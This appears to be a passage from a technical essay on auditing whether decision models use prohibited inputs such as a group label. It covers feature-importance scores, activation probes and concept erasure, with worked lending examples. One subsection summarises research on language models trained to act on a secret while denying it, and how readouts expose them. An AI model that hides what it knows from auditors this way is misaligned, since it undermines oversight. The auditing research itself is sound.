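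In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave hypothetical cases to 265 sitting judges to test whether training and experience that jurors lack would help them ignore such information. Five kinds of information that the judges should have ignored still influenced them: a demand made in settlement talks, a conversation between lawyer and client, an alleged rape victim's sexual history, a plaintiff's criminal record, and information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing. The information influenced judges even when they had just ruled it inadmissible themselves.

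The same judges did disregard information obtained by violating a defendant's right to counsel, and they ignored what a search had found when deciding whether the police had sufficient grounds for it. The ability to ignore one kind of information is therefore poor evidence of the ability to ignore another, so a lender that relies on an instruction would have to test it separately for each fact it wants the model to ignore.

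## Scores of feature importance

Importance scores measure how much each input contributes to a model's output or accuracy. An auditor can calculate them without relying on the model's own explanations. A model may use a prohibited input even when that input scores zero, and this happens often. A score above zero does not always show use either.

### Shuffling one input

To measure permutation importance, an auditor takes a table of applicants whose outcomes are known and shuffles one column, so that each applicant gets someone else's value. The auditor then checks how much less accurate the model becomes. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the result as a ratio:

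model reliance = expected error after shuffling / expected error before shuffling

A ratio of 1 means that shuffling made no difference. Suppose a lender's staff used to decide exactly as model B does, and the lender judges model C by how often it reproduces their decisions. C does so 95% of the time. After the postcodes are shuffled, half of the high-income applicants have a postcode that doesn't match their group, and C reproduces only 75% of the decisions. Its error rises fivefold, from 5% to 25%, so its reliance on postcode is 5. Its reliance on group is 1, because it never reads the group.

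Now suppose the lender scores its models on how well they predict repayment, and applicants repay exactly when their income is high. Model B is right 75% of the time, since its only mistakes are the high-income applicants it refuses from group 1. If the auditor shuffles the group column, B refuses a random half of high-income applicants and is still right 75% of the time. Its reliance on group is therefore 1, although it refuses every member of group 1. Permutation importance measures whether an input helps the model predict, and group affects B's decisions without helping it predict repayment.

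### Sharing out a decision

Shapley values don't depend on accuracy. They come from game theory, as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. Here the players are the inputs, and they divide the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output. Reveal the applicant's inputs one at a time, and note how much the expected output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders:

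φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i, and the first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. SHAP is a popular method and software package for estimating these values.

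The model can't run with missing inputs, so someone has to decide how to fill in the unknown ones. Interventional scores draw them from the whole population, regardless of what is known. Conditional scores draw them from people who share the known inputs. Take an applicant whom model C approves, with a high income, postcode 0 and group 0. These are the probabilities of approval as inputs become known:

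| Known inputs | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Postcode | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Group | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Income and postcode | 1 | 1 |
| Income and group | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Postcode and group | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where the group is known and the postcode is not. The interventional calculation then gives the applicant postcode 0 half the time. The conditional calculation does so 90% of the time, because 90% of group 0 lives there. The next table shows the change from each input in all six orders, always listed as income, postcode, group:

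| Order of revealing | Interventional changes | Conditional changes |
|---|---|---|
| Income, postcode, group | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.50, 0 |
| Income, group, postcode | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.10, 0.40 |
| Postcode, income, group | 0.50, 0.25, 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0 |
| Postcode, group, income | 0.50, 0.25, 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0 |
| Group, income, postcode | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.20 |
| Group, postcode, income | 0.50, 0.25, 0 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.20 |
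| **Average (the Shapley values)** | **0.375, 0.375, 0** | **0.408, 0.208, 0.133** |

Both sets of scores add up to 0.75, apart from rounding. This is the difference between this applicant's approval, which counts as 1, and the average approval rate of 0.25. The conditional scores assign 0.133 of this total to group, even though C never reads group.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider conditional scores a mistake. In their example, a model outputs its first input and ignores the second, but the two inputs are always equal, so conditional scores split the credit equally between them. They argue that scores should measure what happens when someone changes the numbers that go into the program, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. Changing one number leaves the others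 as they were, so the unknown inputs should not depend on the known ones.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that in a fairness analysis, a conditional score could lead an auditor to believe that a model is sensitive to a prohibited feature even when the model does not use it. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but all seven got non-zero conditional scores.

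The argument for conditional scores is that interventional scores test the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland favored conditional scores for risk management because strongly correlated features could otherwise get implausibly large scores.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose, and give an experiment in favour of each. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, then reset each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average. The predicted risk fell much further when they chose the features by interventional score. In the second, they simulated patients' drug responses, which depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They found more of the 40 with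 conditional scores, because these also give credit to genes that the model did not use but that were correlated with genes it did use.

The interventional score is the relevant one for a ban on direct use. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional scores could help detect a model that depends implicitly on a sensitive feature it never receives. Conditional scores detect the link in model C, but they would also give the group feature some credit in model A if high incomes were more common in one group. They therefore can't distinguish proxy use from an ordinary correlation between group and a legitimate reason.

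A feature's score also depends on which columns the auditor includes. If the auditor leaves group out of the calculation for C, the postcode's conditional score is 0.375. Including group reduces it to 0.208. A lender could make a proxy look less important just by adding unused columns that are correlated with it.

### Separating direct from indirect influence

Relative feature importance, the method of König and colleagues, handles model C better. It replaces a feature's value with one drawn from people who share another characteristic that the auditor chooses, and measures the loss of accuracy. The characteristic does not have to be one of the model's inputs.

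For the lender that judges C against its staff's old decisions, shuffling postcodes across all applicants reduces C's accuracy by 20 percentage points. If the auditor shuffles them only within each group, 90% of applicants still have their own group's postcode, so accuracy stays at 95%. Postcode therefore helped C reproduce those decisions only through its link with group.

The method can also allow for influence through routes an auditor considers acceptable. Suppose the auditor accepts that group may affect decisions through education. The auditor first measures a feature's importance relative to education, then relative to education and group together. Any drop from the first measurement to the second is influence from group that education does not account for.

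Sampling from the right people is difficult when there are many inputs, or when they are continuous. The method also has the same weakness as ordinary permutation importance. If the lender judges C by repayment, and only income affects repayment, postcode has no importance relative to any other inputs, even though C refuses half of all high-income applicants because of their postcode.

### Zero scores that hide use

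A Shapley value can also be zero for an input that decides the outcome. Suppose a lender's model gives these scores and approves anyone with at least 65:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 | 60 |
| Low income | 20 | 50 |

The model makes the same decisions as model B. It gives a high-income applicant from group 0 a score of 70. If group is revealed first, the expected score falls from the overall average of 50 to 45, a change of −5. If group is revealed after income, the expected score rises from 65 to 70, a change of +5. The Shapley value of group is the average of these two changes, which is 0. But the same applicant would score 60 as a member of group 1, and the lender would refuse the loan. Income and group are independent here, so the interventional and conditional Shapley values are the same.

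An auditor who looked at everyone would notice a problem, because the Shapley value of group is −10 or +10 for low-income applicants. Since −10 and +10 average to zero, the auditor has to average the absolute values of the scores.

A feature's interventional score can be exactly zero at every point where data can occur, even though the model's output clearly depends on that feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs such a model for data that lie on a ring. Interventional scores also use the model's outputs off the ring, and the model is designed so that these cancel the contribution to the score from its outputs on the ring. An auditor who also calculated scores at points off the ring would have found some that were not zero.

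*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) shows that a protected attribute's score cannot establish equal treatment. In one example, a permitted input x is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the protected attribute is x², and the model outputs x. The attribute's interventional score is zero because the model computes its output from x alone. Its conditional score is also zero, because the average of x is zero whether x² is 1 or 4. But a lender that approved everyone with an output above 1.5 would approve half of the people whose attribute is 4 and nobody whose attribute is 1.

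Mougan Navarro proposes looking at the importance scores of the permitted inputs instead. A second model predicts people's group from those scores, and the original model passes if the predictions are no better than chance. Success is measured as the probability that the second model correctly tells apart one random member of each group, where 0.5 is chance. In comparisons between pairs of racial groups, this probability ranged from 0.598 to 0.795, against 0.501 for groups assigned at random. This is a demanding test of whether groups are treated alike, but a model can fail it without using the protected attribute. For example, a model that used only income would fail wherever incomes differed between groups.

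### Scores and sufficient reasons

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with the logical account of decisions that Darwiche and Hirth use. The paper calls a feature relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one sufficient reason for that decision. Some relevant features had a Shapley value of zero, and some irrelevant features had higher scores than relevant ones.

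One of their small examples can be turned into a lending rule. The lender approves only existing customers with a good payment record and new customers from group 0. Suppose the three features are independent and each is equally likely to take either value. The lender refuses an existing customer from group 0 with a poor record, and the only sufficient reason is being an existing customer with a poor record. Group is irrelevant to this refusal, but its Shapley value is 0.125.

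That score reflects how the lender treats new customers, because the calculation averages over people whose customer status is unknown. It is reasonable evidence that the system uses group, but poor evidence about why this customer was refused. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings can occur with any number of yes-or-no inputs. One objection is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that if a feature crucial to a prediction can score zero, the scores would mislead people however they were interpreted.

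### When a score is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. A method is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

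The theorem concerns questions about small changes, such as whether the output would change if an applicant were slightly older. An auditor who sees only the scores might correctly flag some share of the models that are sensitive to age and clear some share of those that are not. In the worst case, these two shares add up to no more than 100%, which the auditor could match by tossing a coin.

The proof works because the scores depend on the model's behaviour far from the applicant. Suppose a model reads only age and outputs 60 for everyone between 35 and 45. If its average output is 50, age scores +10 for a 40-year-old, although being a little older or younger would not change the output. A developer could change the outputs for people over 70 until the average was 60, and the score would fall to zero. Another model might be very sensitive to age around 40 and get the same scores.

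The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary around the applicant's value, and some of the comparison data lie outside that range.
- The possible models include ones that combine any given behaviour near the applicant with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere.

The first assumption holds for age or income but not for a two-valued group field, which has no nearby values. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet the second assumption, while linear models do not. The lender's model with scores of 70, 60, 20 and 50 shows that an importance score of zero can also mislead for a two-valued field, but this is a single example, not a general theorem.

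A worst-case result also doesn't show how well the methods work on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the methods could identify which features the output was unusually sensitive to, and whether increasing a feature would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images.

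They also criticise how people have interpreted scores in practice. For example, Ruishan Liu and colleagues took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on patients' measured survival.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then querying the model directly. If the output can change only at a limited rate, about 20,000 queries give an over 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in ten features moves the output by more than 1%. By the same formula, one feature would need about five queries. An approve-or-refuse decision has no such limit on its rate of change, because it can flip at any point.

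### Equally accurate models

Feature importance scores describe one model, and another equally accurate model may rely on different inputs. Suppose a form contains an applicant's group and a club membership that always matches it. One model could use the group field and another the club field. They would make the same decision for every real applicant, but the group field would be important only in the first model.

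Fisher and colleagues therefore define model class reliance as the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on an input among all models of a chosen kind that are nearly as accurate as a reference model. If the lowest value is above 1, every accurate model of that kind relies on the input to some degree. If the range includes 1, a model of that kind could be accurate without using the input, but the lender's own model may still use it.

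They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They could not inspect it, so they studied models that reproduced its published scores fairly accurately. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the substitute models relied on those factors as much as COMPAS did. It is also much weaker than a claim that COMPAS did not use them, since a factor can change many decisions without being dominant.

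*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines models retrained on the same data with different random starting values. If a proxy and a permitted feature are strongly correlated and about equally useful, their ranking can reverse from one model to the next, so an audit of a single model is as reliable as a coin toss. The paper recommends training many models and combining their scores, which is sensible for judging a training procedure. But the lender assesses applicants with one particular model. If that model relies on postcode, the lender cannot defend it by showing that the other models rely on income.

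An input can have a high importance score even if the model doesn't need it. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026) studied models trained on 199 protein fragments from 173 genes. The gene's name had a high SHAP score, but retraining without it showed that the models did not need it. Because there was roughly one fragment per gene, the models could learn a weight for each name from a single example. To check whether the score was an artefact, the researchers shuffled the gene names and the two other categorical columns, then retrained each type of model, repeating this five times. This shows how high the name's score is when the name carries no information.

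### What scores are good for

If an input's exact interventional score is not zero, the model's output must depend on that input for at least some combination of the other inputs, though perhaps an impossible one. This follows because an input that the model ignores always scores zero. For a linear model, the score is the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the score is zero for every applicant and the input varies among them, the weight must be zero.

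For larger models, software usually estimates the scores from samples. In Huang and Marques-Silva's tests on small models, SHAP's ranking of features almost never matched the exact ranking. The estimates are more useful for finding inputs to examine further, especially in free text, where an auditor may not know which words to test.

In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on notes from 1,956 spinal operations to predict which patients would go home the next day. The model was supposed to judge this from the patient's condition, but some notes contained the staff's expectations, such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow". Filtering notes by date had not removed these. SHAP feature importance scores showed that the model relied heavily on words like "discharge" and "dc". In the training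 notes, the researchers masked high-scoring words that were also on a prepared list of discharge terms, then retrained the model.

The retrained model found fewer of the patients who went home the next day, 57% instead of 68%, but 66% of its positive predictions were correct, up from 61%. Its probabilities were also more accurate overall. The masked words had much lower scores than before. Cho and colleagues do not claim that the model stopped using the staff's expectations, since it might infer them from the surrounding text. They also did not try masking random words, so some of the change may have come from masking in general. A more direct test would be to delete "tomorrow" from a note that says "likely home tomorrow" and see whether the retrained model's prediction changes.

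## Reading information out of a model's activations

An auditor with white-box access can look for the applicant's group directly in the model's activations. This suits the availability definition, under which a model uses any information that someone can recover from inside it. But whether someone can recover the group depends on the computation they use. An observer with unlimited computing power could recover it from an encrypted form, while a simple program might miss it even when it is unencrypted. To be workable, the definition has to specify how powerful the computation can be. A model then has a piece of information to the extent that a computation of that power can extract it.

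### Training and scoring a probe

The computation is usually a probe. To look for group in a lender's model, an auditor would take these steps:

1. Run the model on a few thousand applicants whose group the auditor knows, and record the activations h at one layer.
2. Train a predictor on most of these records to predict group from h.
3. Score the predictor on the remaining records.

A linear probe multiplies each activation in h by a weight in w, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability: P(group 1) = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A non-linear probe is a small neural network.

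If the groups are equally large, guessing scores 50%. A higher score shows that the activations contain something that predicts group, though it may not be group itself. Model C's activations would include the postcode, so a probe for group would score 90%. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States* (2026) describes a probe that seemed to identify a model's type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed what they could predict from the source of each question, the number of answer options and the length of the response.

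A high score also doesn't show that the model worked out the information, because the probe may have done so itself. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) notes that probes can score well even on networks with random weights. Such a network may scramble its input without losing much of it, and the probe can learn to recover the information. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. The activations could not reflect the random labels, so a probe could only succeed by memorising which word had which label.

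| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Non-linear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The non-linear probe could learn almost anything about a word once it could tell which word it was, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. An auditor could run the same check by giving applicants' names random labels. If a probe learns those labels nearly as well as it learns group, it may be memorising names. However, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas its random label never changes, so the control task may be trivially easy in a way that real language is not.

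### Usable information

Mutual information, unlike a probe's accuracy, doesn't reflect how easily information can be extracted from activations. It is the average number of bits by which seeing the activations reduces an ideal observer's uncertainty about the group. This observer has unlimited computing power, so processing data can never increase mutual information. No layer of a retailer's model could therefore have more mutual information with pregnancy than the raw shopping records, even if the model had computed who was pregnant.

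Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the observer to a chosen set of predictors, V. The remaining uncertainty about Y, given X, is the lowest average penalty that any predictor f in V can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor gives to the true answer y after seeing x. Usable information is the reduction in this penalty from seeing X:

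I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as mutual information. With a smaller V, processing can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which makes a message much easier to learn from without adding any information to it.

An auditor may also want to exclude information that a simpler source already reveals. Hewitt and colleagues published a method for this in 2021, which Hewitt explains in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*. The auditor trains one probe on the simpler source, called the baseline, and another on the baseline together with the activations, then compares their scores. In Hewitt's example, the baseline is each word on its own, and a probe on it tags 75% of a sentence's words correctly, missing one that is used in an unusual way. A probe on hypothetical activations that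 mark only unusual uses gets 25%. A probe on both gets every word right, so the activations add 25 points to the baseline, even though they scored lower than it on their own.

For a lender, the baseline could be the postcode. Group is a coin flip in the lenders' example, so it starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and the postcode leaves 0.469 bits. A linear probe would give these results:

| What the activations hold | Mutual information with group | Usable information | Usable beyond the postcode |
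|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode only | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0 |
| Group | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.469 bits |
| Securely encrypted copy of group | 1 bit | about 0 | about 0 |

The last column distinguishes a model that encodes group from one that encodes only the postcode. But none of these numbers depends on the model's output. Hewitt deliberately doesn't address whether a network uses the information a probe finds, because other people may build new systems on the same activations.

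### Decodable but not used

The classic evidence that models carry information they don't need comes from small language networks. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on ordinary pairs. Much of the information came from ready-made word representations that the networks started with. Without those, accuracy fell to about 63% for both networks, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

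In a further test by Ravichander and colleagues, the task was to say whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes identified which strings contained it at well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task.

Current language models can also carry information to their final layer without using it to answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model chose the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right answer in 73.9% of those cases, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

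Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied mortgage decisions by Gemma-3-12B, an openly available Google model. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with typically Black names and 27.3% of those with typically White names. The average difference between the two sets of activations grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the final layer. Pairs of names from the same racial group produced a much smaller difference. The information was also in a form the model could respond to, since adding a magnified copy of the difference to certain middle layers turned almost all of a sample of approvals into refusals.

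The model gave different decisions in 22 of the pairs (1.5%), 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one. Tripathy and Buckmann read each decision from the model's scores for "approve" and "deny", without random sampling, so the changed name probably caused most of these flips. The flip rate is low, but their conclusion that the model does not use demographic information in its decisions is too strong.

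A probe can also mislead about which activations matter. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that detects whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They split the activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as combinations of a few active features that are often easier to interpret. Of the 100 features the probe weighted most heavily, only 12 were among the 100 that the model's answer was most sensitive to. In repeated tests that deleted 23 features at a time, deleting features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's answer changed 10.5% of answers on average, compared with 5.9% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1.0% for random features.

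Part of a model can also affect its answer even when probes can recover little from that part. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, altering the parts of the network that represented the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but altering them no longer changed the answer.

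### A model that hides a fact it acts on

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models with known secrets to test how well readout methods work when a model conceals something. In one set, based on Gemma 2 9B, each model learned to treat every user as female or every user as male, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The training data never stated the gender, so the models had to infer it from examples such as advice on daily iron intake, which differs for men and women. They then answered new multiple-choice questions almost as accurately as a model that had been told the gender, so they were clearly acting on what they had inferred.

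The auditor, a smaller language model, received one exchange and the results of one readout method, then guessed the gender. The ordinary questions covered subjects like desk posture, where gender is rarely relevant. The direct questions were meant to make the audited model reveal its secret.

| What the auditor saw besides the exchange | Ordinary questions | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 50% |
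| Words that a middle layer's activations would favour as the next word (the "logit lens") | 68% | 66% |
| Words most similar to the activations themselves | 56% | 58% |
| Descriptions of active sparse-autoencoder features | 85% | 87% |
| The model's continuation of a reply that began "My secret is:" or similar | not tested | 95% |
| A message that the model wrote in the user's place | not tested | 98% |

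The same activation readouts did no better than chance on the original Gemma model, so they were detecting something that the training had added. On ordinary questions, the feature descriptions revealed the gender even though the auditor could learn almost nothing from the replies. The two best methods did not read activations, but they required permission to write part of the model's side of the conversation.

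A readout's success with one secret is poor evidence that it will work on another. A second set of models had a secret word and gave hints about it. While they were giving hints, three of the four activation readouts let the auditor name the word about 85% of the time. When the auditor asked for the word directly, none of the four worked more than about 4% of the time. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the word, so the activations may not represent it at that moment. An auditor who read the activations only during refusals could wrongly conclude that the model had no secret.

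The ranking of methods also changes with the type of question. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. In a later comparison on gender, *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) found that this oracle did best on direct questions and a new search-based method did best on ordinary ones, while a sparse-autoencoder readout scored only 58% on direct questions. Tests that use planted secrets can also overstate how well a method works. In an earlier version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained the gender and secret-word models without mixing in unrelated conversations, which made activation readouts unrealistically effective on the secret word.

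### Not found by a probe

A probe's low accuracy can mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. It can also mean that the probe read the wrong part of the activations. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of a model that stores a fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe that reads only the first copy. Deleting that copy makes the probe fail, but a newly trained probe reads the second copy perfectly. When Jiang deleted the direction that a probe relied on in real networks, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked, for example reaching 98.8% compared with 98.7% before the deletion.

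For language models, there is a more general reason to doubt that any information from the prompt is absent from the activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last word. The exceptions are deliberately engineered models, such as one that gives two words identical internal codes. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same activations. They also reconstructed 100 prompts exactly from the activations at every word in one layer of GPT-2, a small model.

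If the prompt says "group: 1", an observer with enough computing power could recover that fact from the activations, even if a probe fails to find it. The observer could also recover it from the output, given the exact probability of every possible next word. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof of this but notes that real models store numbers with limited precision. A bare "approve" or "refuse" reveals far less. Under an availability definition that assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, every language model would count as using everything in its prompt, so banning the use of information would mean banning it from the prompt.

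A model may still infer a person's demographic group after it is deleted from the prompt. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) gave language models anonymised CVs with cues such as languages and hobbies. The models identified ethnicity with scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980, where 1 is perfect.

### The argument from absence

Absence would be valuable evidence if an auditor could establish it. Let G be the applicant's group, Z a set of activations, and D the decision. If the rest of the model computes D from Z alone, then

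I(G; D) ≤ I(G; Z)

where I is mutual information. If Z carries no information about group, neither does the decision, however complicated the later computation is.

For this argument to work, the activations the auditor examines must cover every path to the output. The last word's activations at a middle layer are not enough, because later words in a language model can draw on the activations of all earlier words. The auditor must also rule out every possible way of extracting the group, and a failed probe rules out only one kind. The inequality does not hold for usable information, because later layers can do calculations that the probe could not. For example, if group is the xor of two activations, a linear probe may fail to detect it even though the next layer recovers it easily. And if the group is in the prompt, Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem means that Z almost certainly carries it.

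The argument is more practical when an engineer limits what one part of the system can pass to another. Suppose one program reads the application and passes only "high income" or "low income" to a second program, which makes the decision. The auditor can then count how often each value occurs in each group. With 10,000 applicants per group, the difference between the two rates would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. But if incomes differ between the groups, the value carries information about group and the argument fails.

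A model may have read the group even if no probe can recover it from an activation. For example, the lender that approves high-income applicants from group 0 and low-income applicants from group 1 approves half of each group. Suppose a single activation Z is 1 for the applicants it approves and 0 for everyone else. No probe on Z, however powerful, can guess the group better than chance, even though the group affects every decision.

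Conditional probing detects the group information in this lender's Z. Someone who knows both Z and the applicant's income can work out the group exactly, so Z adds a full bit beyond the income. The auditor should test whether Z carries information about group once everything else on the form is known. If it carries none, and applicants from both groups exist for every combination of the other fields, Z must be the same for both members of every matched pair, and the model makes no direct use of group. Earlier layers may still have read the group and discarded it, like the program that copies x and then subtracts it.

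The second condition is essential. In the three-copies example, the name and the club already reveal the group, so Z adds nothing, and even a model that decides by group alone would pass this test.

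## Removing or altering information inside the model

A probe can show that a model's activations contain an applicant's group, but not whether anything later in the model depends on it. An auditor with white-box access can test this by changing the activations partway through a run and seeing whether the decision changes.

Harding's account of representation sets out what such a test has to achieve. Besides information and use, it has a third criterion, misrepresentation, meaning that the activations can be wrong about the property. Each criterion has a test:

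- Information: a probe can predict the property from the activations.
- Use: removing the information from the activations makes the model do its task worse.
- Misrepresentation: where the activations indicate the wrong value, correcting it makes the model do better.

Suppose a language model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the reason, editing the activations until probes label the word a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

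The test for use has two conditions. First, the edit must reduce what every plausible probe can recover, because nobody knows how the later layers read the information. If those layers can still read it after the edit, the edit will have no effect, even if the model uses the information. Second, the edit must leave every other property unchanged, or any change in behaviour may have another cause. Harding accepts that experiments can only approximate this, for example by training many different probes.

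As with permutation importance, an auditor checking a ban on using information should count any change in decisions, rather than look for worse performance. If erasing the group made model B predict repayment better, then by Harding's definition B was not using the group for that task, even if its decisions changed.

### Erasing a concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested what BERT, an early language model, needs in order to predict words:

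1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as each word's part of speech, from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relied on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until probes do hardly better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Pass the remaining activations to the rest of the model and see how its predictions change.

Any large edit does some damage, so the experiment also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

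| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

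Probes could detect where phrases start from BERT's internal representations, but erasing this information did not hurt its predictions, so the last part of the model apparently did not need it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. When BERT could not see the word it had to predict, however, erasing the information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing information at random did.

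The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because BERT has only 768 activations per word at each layer, so removing any 738 directions destroys almost all the information in them. Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased property back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other information too.

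### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a much less destructive way to erase a property. They prove that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average activations. Their formula makes the averages equal while changing the activations x as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, P picks out the part associated with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's activations to erase part of speech, which had 18 categories. The method Elazar and colleagues used removed 360 and still left some of the information.

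LEACE's guarantee applies to predictions scored by penalties that grow steeply with the size of an error, so it does not cover a simple cut-off. Suppose an activation is always 0 for group 0, and for group 1 it is 1 for 90% of people and −9 for the rest. Both groups average 0, so LEACE leaves the activation unchanged. But a lender that approved everyone with a value below 0.5 would approve all of group 0 and only 10% of group 1. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that equal averages do not stop a linear score from ranking one group above the other.

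Averages that are equal across two groups overall can also differ within subgroups. For the lender that applies opposite income rules to the two groups, an activation that records approval has the same average in both, so LEACE would not change it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts LEACE's condition with one that applies within each stratum of the task, which here would mean checking high and low incomes separately.

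A test by Belrose and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from BERT's activations on short biographies. Within a profession, the classifier's success rate typically differed between men and women by 19.8 percentage points. Erasing gender from the activations reduced this gap to 8.4 points, but retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised it to 15.8. The erasure had equalised men and women overall but not within each profession.

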